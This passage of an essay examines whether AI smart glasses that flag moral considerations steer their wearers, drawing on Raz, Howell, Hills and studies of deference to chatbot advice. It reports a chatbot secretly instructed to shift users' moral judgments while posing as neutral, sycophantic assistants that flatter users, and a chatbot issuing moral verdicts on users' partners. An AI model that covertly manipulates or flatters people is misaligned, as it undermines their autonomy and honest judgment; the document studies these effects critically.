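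The third row treats the promise as one consideration to weigh among several, and Raz would probably object. Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* lists promises among the many things Raz hoped to explain with reasons that exclude other reasons. If Raz is right, her promise excludes some of the team's interests from consideration instead of outweighing them. Displaying the promise beside the team's need on the lens, as two things to compare, therefore presupposes a particular view of how promises bind.

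Moore's list also includes deference to experts, which makes advice harder to distinguish from instruction. According to McMyler, Raz thinks people benefit from an expert's advice only if they let it replace their own assessment of the evidence, as a layperson might when a climate scientist explains what is causing global warming. McMyler doubts that reasons for belief can exclude one another in quite this way, but agrees that there is a kind of authority over belief. Whether a moral advisor decides for the wearer depends largely on which assessment the wearer gives up. The person with the washing machine can trust a report about the power grid and still decide for herself whether to wait, but if she accepts "It would be wrong to run it now" in the same way, she gives up the decision as well.

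Raz does not think it is always a mistake to let someone else decide. He argues that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The glasses might pass this test for reminders, since software can retrieve a week-old promise more reliably than a tired person can. But there is no agreed way to measure how often they are right about whether a promise outweighs a team's needs.

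Two objections further weaken the case for obeying a device. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's condition that followers must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. A wearer would struggle to meet this condition because she sees the device's flags but may never learn which features it missed. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. It might show that the team leader would be foolish to ignore the glasses, but not that she owes them obedience.

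A device can also settle a question for its wearer without being presented as an authority. McMyler discusses someone who does not know where a lecture is and follows a group of people going to it. They have not told him anything, so McMyler denies that they have authority over him, but the follower still lets their belief replace his own search. The team leader could likewise take the flag "You promised to keep this private" as the end of the matter. Raz's distinction is clear in theory, but the wording of a message does not determine whether a particular wearer will weigh it or let it settle the question.

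### Describing a scene and ordering someone to help

In the closest test of this with worn displays, *Exploring the Effects of Head-Mounted Augmented Reality on Helping Behaviour*, Rixen, Belz and colleagues (2023) showed people in the United States mock-up videos of the view through future smart glasses. The methods section reports 293 participants, after 29 of 322 responses were excluded, but the abstract gives 294. In one scene, a person carrying a tray of coffee and cake cannot get through a door, and in the other, a larger man threatens someone while a bystander looks on. About half of the participants imagined being the wearer, and the rest imagined being the person in need.

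The glasses showed either nothing about the person in need or one of five overlays. These resemble the five levels of help, except that none involves the device acting for the wearer. Rixen and colleagues based the overlays on the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley's account of the steps that lead a bystander to help: noticing, recognising an emergency, accepting responsibility, knowing what to do and deciding. After each video, participants imagined that the wearer had helped and rated their agreement with statements about the device from 1 to 7. The table gives the wearers' average ratings across both scenes.

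| Overlay, as worded in the door scene | "The AR device influenced my decision to help" | "The main reason I helped was the AR device" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| A marker on the person | Not significantly higher | Not significantly higher |
| "There is a person not getting through the door." | 2.92 | Not significantly higher |
| The same, with "You can help." | 2.52 | 2.22 |
| The same, with "You can help by opening the door for them" | 2.96 | 2.54 |
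| "Go help by opening the door for them" | 2.86 | 2.50 |

Would-be helpers said a plain description influenced them about as much as an order. This is the most important result for a device that only flags considerations, because it suggests that people may not feel much difference between a description and a recommendation. The ratings of the main reason slightly support drawing the line elsewhere, between describing a scene and telling the wearer "You can help." But the groups had only 24 or 25 people each, and the differences among the text overlays are small.

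All these averages are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on the whole the helpers denied that the device had influenced them. They may have been right, since no overlay significantly changed how much they thought the person needed help, how responsible they felt, whether they knew how to help or how willing they were to do so. Without any overlay, their willingness already averaged 5.66 in the door scene and 4.29 in the attack. Rixen and colleagues suspect that the videos left little for the overlays to add because the camera pointed straight at the person in need. The instructions may also have raised the influence ratings by asking participants to imagine that the wearer had helped with the overlays' support.

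The overlays did affect how people felt. A marker alone lowered reported anxiety from 4.77 to 3.69 on a 10-point scale, averaged over the two scenes. Compared with no overlay, every text overlay was associated with less anxiety in the door scene and more in the attack scene. This difference between the scenes was significant for three of the four text overlays, including the plain description. A true sentence can therefore make a situation more frightening, and earlier research has found that fear holds people back from helping.

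People who imagined receiving the help rated the device's influence on the helper at 3.84, while those who imagined giving it rated that influence at 2.65. Recipients were also less sure that the helper would have acted without the device (4.96 against 5.93) and thought helpers had less control over their actions (5.33 against 6.00). Both groups saw the same videos, so different information cannot explain the gap. Helpers may underestimate the influence of such a device, or the people they help may overestimate it.

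The participants only imagined these scenes, and what people say they would do often differs from what they do. The overlays also described people who were plainly visible, whereas the team leader is no longer thinking about her promise, so a description of it would give her far more new information. The experiment is better evidence of how people explain their decisions than of what caused them.

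### Steering through questions

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a supposedly neutral conversation partner could change people's judgments. In a Hong Kong laboratory, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one event, a manager promotes a relative who is doing her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. Four of the conversations were about the event, and four were small talk, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events once more.

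In the conversations about events, the chatbot had hidden instructions to shift each participant's rating. It was to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and for a rating of exactly 5 it chose a direction at random. The prompt described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and prohibited it from ever revealing its direction. To make people stricter, it was to stress matters such as foreseeable harm, the duties of a role and the number of people affected. To make them more lenient, it was to stress matters such as motives, pressure and whether the damage could be undone. It was to raise these points through questions and comparisons, and to end every reply with an open question.

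| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards stricter ratings (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Steered towards more lenient ratings (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People's judgements shifted by about 1.3 points when the chatbot steered them towards strictness and by half a point when it steered them towards leniency, and neither change had faded two weeks later. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed by smaller amounts and less consistently. Participants found the steering chatbot and the small-talk chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but a person can like a chatbot and still suspect it of steering them.

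The main weakness of the experiment is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. This drift does not explain the immediate change, because ratings of comparable events followed by small talk did not change significantly over the same few minutes. It could explain part of the later result for leniency, since high ratings in the small-talk condition had also fallen significantly by the follow-up. Discussing both sides evenly might also make people's views more moderate. To separate the effect of presenting only one side from the effect of discussing the event at all, the experiment would need a group that had a balanced discussion, or a chatbot that pushed some people from 7 towards 9.

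Even so, the result is troubling for the Socratic assistant. This chatbot did much of what that proposal recommends, asking questions, showing respect and stating no verdict. A person talking to it could also have accepted each point as relevant, since a manager's motives and duties both bear on nepotism. The chatbot steered her through its rule for choosing which of them to raise. A flag is much shorter than a five-minute conversation, but a worn device could apply the same rule many times a day.

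### Selection, order, emphasis and silence

Even a device that presents both sides can determine the outcome by selecting which considerations to show for each. Suppose the weights are the same as before, the lens has room for one consideration in favour of giving the reason and one against, and the team leader has time to think only about those two.

| What the lens displays | Total for giving the reason |
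|---|---|
| The promise and the team's need to plan | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| The promise and fairness to whoever takes over the work | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| His privacy and the team's need to plan | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| His privacy and fairness to whoever takes over the work | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Every version is accurate and includes something from each side, and she does all the weighing herself. But she keeps quiet in the first two cases, gives the reason in the third, and has no clear answer in the fourth. She would be harder to steer if she remembered the missing considerations on her own, but the device is meant for moments when she doesn't.

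Like a directive, selection keeps certain reasons out of the decision. But the team leader knows when the head of personnel has told her to set the team's needs aside, and she can object, whereas she sees no instruction to object to when the lens leaves something out. The earlier test would not detect the omission either, because her decision still responds to every reason she sees, even though someone else chose those reasons.

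Not every selection decides for the wearer. A friend who whispers "you promised" also selects a consideration, but most people would call that a reminder. One sensible way to distinguish informing from steering is by the rule behind the choice. The friend mentions the promise because it is important and the team leader seems to have forgotten it, and would mention the team's needs if she had forgotten those instead. Teng and colleagues' chatbot chose considerations by which way they would move a rating. Both rules could produce the same flag, so the wearer can't tell from one message whether the device is informing or steering her.

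The order of considerations matters most when time is short. If the lens displays two lines and the team leader reads only one before she answers, the order has in effect determined which consideration she takes into account. If the device speaks instead, she may miss the first consideration while a colleague is still talking, and the last one is then the easiest to remember.

Emphasis can change how much weight the wearer gives a consideration, even when the words stay the same. The glasses could display "You promised to keep this private" in small grey letters, or say it aloud in an urgent voice whenever somebody returns to the subject. They could also play last week's recording of her colleague's voice. Each version reports the same fact, but the strongest could lead her to count the promise as 8 instead of 4. The feelings a true message causes may have little to do with its importance,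 as with the description of the attack in the experiment by Rixen and colleagues.

Silence is the hardest of the four to notice. If the glasses usually flag information shared in confidence, a wearer may take their silence to mean that she is free to speak, even though they did not pick up last week's conversation. She then treats the device much as the man looking for the lecture treats the crowd. An employer could make this worse by announcing that any answer the glasses do not flag is acceptable. Silence would then count as official permission, even if it was caused only by a dead battery. Raz notes that, similarly, someone can make a binding contract without realising it, because signing is the kind of act people normally perform to bind themselves.

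These small influences can also add up. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, imagine Reko, a busy father whose phone and wearables prompt him to act efficiently. They also schedule his tasks and draft his replies. At first all goes well, but over time his choices come from the device instead of his own will, and he feels that he is no longer in charge. Reko's assistant makes recommendations, so it does more than a device that only flags considerations. But the example shows why judging messages one at a time is not enough, since he could have refused almost any single prompt.

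### Responsibility after a flag

Telakivi and colleagues consider someone a moral agent, and so open to praise and blame, if she can choose freely, can deliberate in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on the result. A person can have these abilities to different degrees, and in some situations but not others. Even someone who has them may have an excuse for a particular act, such as inadvertence, mistake or coercion. Whether a device makes its wearer more or less responsible depends on how it affects these abilities and excuses.

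In another of their imagined cases, Riku wants to take other people's feelings into account but can't recognise them. Without help, he often doesn't notice that he has upset someone, so he can't deliberate about what to do. A smart helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices gives him the missing information, and once he has learned to use it, he becomes responsible in situations where he wasn't before.

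An accurate flag does something similar on a smaller scale. If the team leader reveals the reason because she forgot her promise, she has a partial excuse, which she loses if she read the flag first. The device leaves the decision to her but makes her more answerable for it. This is fair only if she had a real chance to take in the message. A log might record that the lens displayed it 1.5 seconds before she spoke, but not whether she read it. If most of the day's earlier flags were false alarms, whoever set the threshold is partly to blame for her habit of ignoring them.

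False information from a device can reduce the wearer's responsibility. Telakivi and colleagues describe a character, Jari, who buys a memory enhancer that sometimes gives him vivid images of events that never happened, and he starts to base moral decisions on them. If the glasses wrongly indicated to the team leader that her colleague had agreed to share the reason, her mistake could excuse her for acting on it. How far it did would depend on whether she had grounds for suspicion and time to check. Telakivi and colleagues say that responsibility may lie with the designer in some circumstances and with the user in others, and they expect no single answer for all devices.

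It is harder to judge a slanted selection of true considerations than a false statement. The wearer seems to meet all three conditions, because what she read was true, she weighed it and nobody forced her, but she did not know that someone had chosen the considerations to move her in one direction. It is probably fairest to hold her responsible for how she weighed the considerations she was shown, and to hold the people who set the direction partly responsible for those left out. They cannot excuse themselves by saying that the device never recommended anything.

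Following good guidance can also end badly. In the attack scene, the overlay that proposed a solution suggested that the wearer loudly ask the bystander to join her in helping the victim, in line with advice from the German police. Rixen and colleagues ask who would be liable if a wearer took all the right steps and still got hurt, and compare this to the debate about accidents with self-driving cars. They add that a wearer could use the device as a scapegoat if other people disapproved of the help. That excuse would be weaker if the device only described the situation, because the wearer would have chosen the response herself.

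The same uncertainty affects praise. In the video experiment, people who imagined being helped rated their gratitude to the device at 3.59 out of 7, while helpers guessed it would be 2.60. Telakivi and colleagues give the example of Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD whose anxiety sometimes drives him to bully his teammates. His coach used to praise him when, on rare occasions, he managed with enormous effort to restrain himself. Restraint takes much less effort with a smartwatch that warns him of an anxiety attack and reminds him to calm down, so it is unclear whether he deserves less credit or just as much for the same good intention. The team leader's colleague might wonder about this if he found out that she had kept his secret only after her glasses reminded her. He could reasonably be grateful to her, since she still had to care about what the glasses pointed out.

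### Responsibility after silence

If the glasses had displayed nothing and the team leader had given the reason, she could hardly excuse herself by saying that the glasses had not warned her. She made the promise, and wearing a device that might remind her of it did not make the manufacturer responsible for keeping it. Forgetting would partly excuse her, just as it would have without the glasses.

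The strength of her excuse could depend on why she relied on the glasses. If she knew they often missed things and stopped trying to remember confidences anyway, she is also to blame for that earlier choice. If the maker advertised that the glasses would catch every confidence, or her employer told her to trust them, part of the blame would shift to the maker or the employer. Telakivi and colleagues similarly think that responsibility depends partly on whether people chose to use a device and knew the risks. They add that choosing becomes harder as more of daily life relies on such technology.

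Riku has a better excuse than the team leader when his device gives no warning. He relies on the helmet because he cannot recognise distress himself, so if it fails to detect that he has upset someone, nobody could fairly expect him to notice, just as if he had no helmet. The team leader could have remembered without help, and so can be at fault for a missed flag that would leave Riku blameless.

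When a device fails to warn its wearer, the maker's responsibility depends on the cause. Missing a whispered sentence is an ordinary microphone fault, but a maker that sets the warning threshold high to prevent complaints shares responsibility for the breaches of confidence that go unflagged as a result. Likewise, if John chose settings that keep his glasses from flagging the officer's abuse, he cannot use the lack of a warning as an excuse.

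## Evidence on how far people defer to moral advice from AI

A device's maker deserves more of the blame for its bad advice if most people find such advice hard to resist. Researchers have studied how readily people follow moral advice from AI in online experiments, on a military course and in real conversations with a chatbot. None of these studies used a wearable device, and in most the AI gave verdicts, which a device that only flags considerations would not do.

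### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means following the device when it is wrong and one would have judged correctly alone. To measure it, an experimenter asks people for their answer, shows them the device's answer and then asks them again. The experimenter then takes the cases in which the person was right at first and the device was wrong, and calculates the share in which the person switched to the device's answer.

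Suppose 50 wearers correctly remember that they made no promise, and their glasses wrongly display "You promised to keep this private." If 10 of them come to believe it, the overreliance rate is 20%. If the glasses make this mistake in 5% of the cases that wearers would have judged correctly alone, wearers end up wrong in 1% of those cases (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). A fairly high overreliance rate can therefore cause few errors if the device is seldom wrong.

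The calculation works because whether the wearer made a promise is a matter of fact. But people disagree about whether the team leader's promise outweighs her team's need to plan, so they would also disagree about which advice was wrong. An experimenter could use only cases nearly everyone agrees on, such as whether John should have reported the police officer, but few people would want advice on those. People also sometimes change their answer after understanding a good reason, which can be an improvement.

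Some researchers therefore record people's verdicts before and after advice and count the changes. Others randomly assign two groups opposite advice and measure how far their verdicts follow it. One group receives bad advice, whichever answer is right. Some researchers also ask people for their reasons, which might reveal whether they weighed the considerations themselves or simply did as the adviser said.

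### ChatGPT's advice in trolley cases

Two weeks after its release in 2022, ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used six of these answers in an online experiment, reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. Participants in the United States read one answer and then judged one of two versions of the trolley dilemma. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Half the participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and the rest read that it came from "a moral advisor".

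The advice influenced verdicts in both versions. In the bridge version, where most people normally refuse to push, it reversed the majority verdict. To test whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible, Krügel and colleagues then repeated the bridge experiment with two of the answers in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), showing some participants the recommendation without its supporting argument. The table gives the share of people who thought pushing the stranger was right.

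| Experiment and source of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| First, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Second, moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Second, moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| Second, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Second, ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |

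The gap is a minimum estimate of how many people's verdicts depended on the advice. In the first experiment, at least 38 in 100 people advised by ChatGPT would have given the other answer if they had read the opposite advice. That is a very large effect for a few sentences from a chatbot, but it doesn't measure overreliance, because nobody gave a verdict before reading the advice.

Krügel and colleagues seem to go slightly too far in concluding that knowing the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. The gap was smaller for ChatGPT than for the moral advisor in every comparison, and in the first experiment the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). People may discount a chatbot's moral advice a little, but not nearly enough to cancel its influence.

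Participants were also poor judges of that influence. In the first experiment, 80% said they would have reached the same verdict without advice. But the verdicts they said they would have reached alone still followed the advice, when they should have been much the same in both groups if participants were right. Participants thought that only 67% of other people would have stuck to the same answer, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Makers should therefore put little trust in wearers' own reports of whether a device influences them.

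Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, which left 767 of 1,851 people in the first experiment and 1,269 in the second. They planned this exclusion in advance, and it makes sense to study people who understood the advice. But those who paid no attention to it were presumably more likely to forget it, so the gap might have been smaller among all participants.

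More surprisingly, a bare recommendation worked as well as a reasoned one in the second experiment. Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6 for ChatGPT), but they followed it no more often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant, so people take any advice as a way out and find reasons for it afterwards. This fits the data, but the experiment did not measure distress. Alternatively, deleting the argument may have removed little, because the transcripts began with questions such as whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others, which already contain the main reason for pushing.

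Krügel and colleagues report that, after these experiments, ChatGPT began to identify the trolley dilemma and stopped recommending either answer. However, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* presents evidence that its advice on the same two dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A consistent lean could matter more than random advice because it pushes all users in the same direction, instead of some one way and some the other.

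### People who distrust a machine's morals

People do not seem to regard chatbots as moral experts. In the second trolley experiment, participants rated the moral authority of ChatGPT at 2.28 out of 6, compared with 2.91 for the unnamed moral advisor. Among those who followed advice that came with an argument, people advised by ChatGPT rated their advisor's authority lower than people advised by the moral advisor did (2.79 against 3.19), but found the identical advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues think these people called the advice plausible to justify following it, because they could not say they had listened to an authority.

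In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether distrust protects people who know their adviser well. Reviewing earlier work, they note that people may rate AI advice as more capable than human advice and still consider humans more trustworthy on moral matters. In the study, 62 American military cadets worked with an assistant for three months as part of a course. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both did the same job, which included gathering intelligence and checking targets.

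The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians, with 4 million. Each cadet made a first choice, then chose again after reading the assistant's advice to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. The assistant then advised minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet chose a third time.

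After the first advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%). The groups are so small that the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The cadets' written comments differed more than their behaviour. One wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Another did not trust "the morals of a computer". One cadet called the human adviser an idiot, but none questioned his capacity for moral reasoning.

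The first advice had little lasting effect. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original answer. Overall, 19 cadets ended more protective of civilians than they began, and only one ended less protective. The cadets were therefore not equally open to advice in both directions. But everyone received both pieces of advice in the same order, so the second may have had more effect partly because it came last.

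Cadets' statements that they were just following the adviser never exceeded 8% of the explanations. Most cited the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the duties of soldiers. Tossell and colleagues infer that the advice changed how cadets weighed these considerations and did not produce blind obedience. That may be right, but people who deferred and found reasons afterwards would write much the same explanations, so asking for reasons does not reliably distinguish moral deference from persuasion.

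Many cadets distrusted the advice, rejected it and explained why. As a group, though, cadets advised by a robot shifted their views as much as those advised by a person. A wearer who says she would never take moral advice from a pair of glasses may still be influenced by it.

### Asking a chatbot who is right

In experiments, people receive advice whether or not they want it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people ask for in ordinary life, using about 1.5 million randomly sampled consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model screened out those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest.

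One rating concerned users who hand their moral judgments over to the AI, so that its values could override theirs. In mild cases, a user occasionally asks what Claude thinks but makes the final decision. In severe cases, the user systematically relies on Claude to judge right and wrong. According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occurred in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, which would be about 700 in the sample. Mild cases of this and two related problems occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

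These averages include many conversations in which no moral question could arise, since software development alone made up about 40% of use. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three problems occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The team leader's question about her colleague would belong in the relationships and lifestyle group, even though it came up at work.

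Sharma and colleagues then examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude for moral judgments. Claude most often acted as a moral arbiter by judging somebody's character, for instance by calling a user's partner toxic or narcissistic. It also told users what to do and declared behaviour right or wrong. Nearly all the users had asked for such verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong". They rarely pushed back, and in some of the severe cases they decided to end a relationship based on what Claude had said.

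This is good evidence that some people want moral verdicts from AI and accept them, but weaker evidence that the verdicts changed their minds. Transcripts do not record what users thought beforehand, and they seldom record what happened afterwards. Somebody who asks "am I wrong?" may have decided already and want reassurance. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly come to hold a moral judgment at odds with their own values, but they could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. They did find people who regretted sending messages written by Claude, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

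The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one. The results may not apply to other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users. They apply even less directly to a wearable that speaks unasked, since most of these people had sought a verdict.

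The scale used in the study has a more basic limitation when applied to devices that only flag considerations. It gives the lowest rating, which is the best, to an assistant that offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values. A device that flags considerations would usually score well by definition, whatever its effect on the wearer. The chatbot that posed as a neutral coach while steering people's judgments might have scored well too.

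### Assistants that flatter

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave better ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to harm their beliefs, moral judgments or actions, but lower ratings to those in which they showed regret about a judgment or an action. Training an assistant on immediate approval could therefore encourage reliance that some users later regret.

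The easiest way to win people's approval is to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested its effects in two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants. In one study, people considered an imagined conflict with another person. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with an assistant that either flattered them or did not.

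Flattery made people rate themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 in the real ones. It also made them less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. The smaller effects in the live conversations about real conflicts are probably a better guide to ordinary use, because those people knew the history of the conflict and had their own view of it. But these conversations lasted only eight rounds, and someone who carries an assistant could discuss the same conflict every day.

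The overreliance measure would mostly miss the effects of flattery. It counts people who were right on their own and switched to a wrong answer, whereas flattery mainly makes people who were already wrong more confident in their answer. If the team leader tells her team why her colleague is absent and asks that evening whether she did anything wrong, a flattering assistant could tell her that she was being open with her team. She would not change her mind, but she would be less likely to apologise to him.

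*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares flattery with other ways of responding and reports the longer-term effect stated in its title. The researchers gave their assistants the same instructions on tone and style and varied only how they responded to people's views. One agreed, another stayed impartial and presented several perspectives, and in two of the studies a third offered counterarguments. The impartial assistant is fairly close to a device that flags considerations, but it served mainly as a comparison for the flattering one.

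*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four assistants, from an objective one to a strongly flattering one, in discussions of contested opinions and in feedback on people's own writing. It separates how much users like an assistant from what they think or write after using it. The maker of a moral advisor would need to do the same. Wearers may rate a reminder of a broken promise poorly even if it leads them to apologise, and a device that learned from those ratings could flatter them just by leaving such reminders out.

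### Verdicts and considerations

Most of this evidence comes from cases in which people were given a verdict. In the trolley experiments and the cadet study, the adviser recommended an answer. In the Claude conversations, users mostly asked for a judgment and got one, and the flattering assistants told people they were in the right. These results suggest what might happen if a wearable made recommendations. Two smaller studies come closer to testing what happens when AI supplies considerations.

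In *Anger Speaks Louder?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people decide four moral dilemmas, such as whether to pay a ransom that would fund further violence or refuse and let a hostage die. An AI assistant then described the harmful consequences of the person's choice in 30 to 35 words, and the person decided again. The researchers analysed 142 of the 147 people who finished. Depending on the dilemma, 9% to 18% of decisions changed.

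That is much less than the 48% of cadets who changed their answer, but the two studies differ too much to show that considerations influence people less than recommendations do. The cadets had five options, so a small adjustment counted as a change, whereas these participants had only two. The assistant also always opposed the participant's choice, so it was not neutral. No group decided twice without a message in between, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

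The way the assistant delivered the message had a clearer effect. Each participant saw the words in a chat bubble animated to express anger, one animated to express sadness, or a plain one. On a scale from −3 to 3, people's certainty moved away from their first decision by 0.81 points with the angry bubble, 0.45 with the sad one and 0.34 with the plain one. The angry bubble had a significantly larger effect than either of the others, although people trusted all three about equally. This supports the earlier point that emphasis can steer people even when the words stay the same.

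Choi's (2026) pilot study, *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, measured how many perspectives people raised rather than whether they changed their verdicts. The 29 participants imagined being a manager whose company was hiding a product defect from customers. Ten could not use AI, ten could use it if they wished, and nine had to consult it before answering. Three coders counted the perspectives named in each answer, such as those of customers, regulators or engineers, without knowing which group the answer came from.

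People who had to use AI named significantly more perspectives on average (2.30) than people in the other two groups (0.87 in each). They did not name significantly more counterarguments to their own view (1.96, compared with 1.47 without AI and 1.53 with optional AI). Most people in all three groups wanted the company to tell its customers, but Choi had chosen a case on which he expected nearly everyone to agree, so this result does not show whether AI affects people's verdicts.

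With 29 people, a few unusual answers could account for much of the difference. Choi also recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The chatbot may have supplied the extra perspectives, and participants may have named them without weighing them. Participants were also free to ask the chatbot for a verdict. In the group with optional AI, only one person reported using it, while six said they had not and three did not answer, which supports the case for a device that speaks without being asked.

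Neither study isolates the effect of a device that flags considerations without recommending a verdict. The second trolley experiment came close, since some participants received a recommendation with an argument and others received the recommendation alone, but no group received the argument alone. If such a group's verdicts still followed whichever side the argument favoured, leaving out the recommendation would not be enough to prevent steering. But some of those people might have recognised a good reason rather than deferred. To find out how many were deferring, an experimenter could sometimes flag a promise that nobody had made, because following that flag would plainly be a mistake.

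## What is lost, if anything, when a person defers

The team leader might lose something by deferring on moral questions even when the advice is good. To separate this loss from the harm of bad advice, suppose her glasses recommend what to do and she knows they are always right. She keeps every confidence she should, without ever asking why.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines such an adviser as a phone app called Google Morals. He happily lets Google Maps direct him around New York, but he thinks something is wrong with letting an app settle moral questions, even if its answers are correct.

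Howell defines deference by what keeps a belief in place, not by what first prompted it. Suppose the team leader reads "Leave out the reason" and then remembers her promise. If the promise is what now convinces her, she is no longer deferring. If she would drop the view as soon as she stopped trusting the glasses, she still is. He also distinguishes several kinds of deference, including these three:

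| Kind of deference | What the wearer takes on trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | A non-moral fact that matters morally | The power grid is under strain |
| Derivative | How her own values apply to a case | A total calculated from the weights she gave her values |
| Foundational | The value itself | Promises matter, for someone who never thought they did |

Howell sees little wrong with the first kind, finds the second somewhat troubling and the third most troubling. He also thinks deferring to oneself would be odd. A person with amnesia who discovers that she used to think abortion wrong should not simply adopt that view again, although she could reasonably relearn her husband's name this way. This is a problem for iSAGE, the proposed model trained on a user's record. Even if it predicted the user's judgment correctly, she would still be taking that judgment on trust.

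### Knowing what is right without understanding why

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that a person can learn what is right from a bare verdict, but argues that she usually can't gain moral understanding this way. Hills describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why "I should not tell the team the reason" is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also draw that conclusion from "I promised him," identify the promise as the explanation when given the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. Suppose the team leader later sees a colleague's salary on a screen. She has promised nothing this time, so she has to work out whether what made the first disclosure wrong applies here too, and she may have no idea if she has only ever obeyed the glasses.

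Always-right glasses would remove this disadvantage for as long as she wore them, because she could ask again. Hills's second argument does not depend on new cases. Kant described two shopkeepers who give correct change, one from duty and one from self-interest, and only the first acts with moral worth. Hills adds someone who gives correct change only because he was told it is right. He means well, but he does not act on the reasons that make the action right, so she thinks his action lacks moral worth too. The abstract *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* describes Hills's ideal as being one's own moral compass rather than merely having access to one, as a wearer of the glasses would.

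Howell disagrees about the motive. Two people may learn from a priest that lying is wrong. One may then tell the truth because the priest said so, and the other because lying is wrong. The second seems to act for the right reason, even though she learned it from the priest. This weakens the argument but does not quite defeat it, because she may still not know what makes lying wrong.

A loss of understanding may not fully explain what is wrong with deferring either. Howell describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it but can't explain her reasons, and Urkel, who can explain everything but has to look up whether causing needless pain is bad. Ursula seems the better person. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, the philosopher Paulina Sliwa argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand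 experience matters. For example, someone whose own illness became office gossip may have learned something that she could not learn by being told the correct verdict.

Hills thinks some people should practise judging for themselves, while others should find somebody who can tell them what to do. She compares moral judgment to drinking. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but some people who try to copy her will fail and would do better not to try. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if relying on reliable advice is less than ideal, people would not necessarily do better to disregard it. The team leader would not understand her promise any better by ignoring a correct recommendation.

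### A character that the advice bypasses

Howell thinks the problem lies in the person who defers, not in what she does. On his broadly Aristotelian view, a virtue is a reliable disposition to act, feel and believe in certain ways that support one another. In his example, Gary distrusts his own moral intuitions and looks everything up. He has one real virtue, since he wants to get things right and is good at it. But his actions do not express honesty or generosity, because they come from the advice rather than from whatever honesty or generosity he has.

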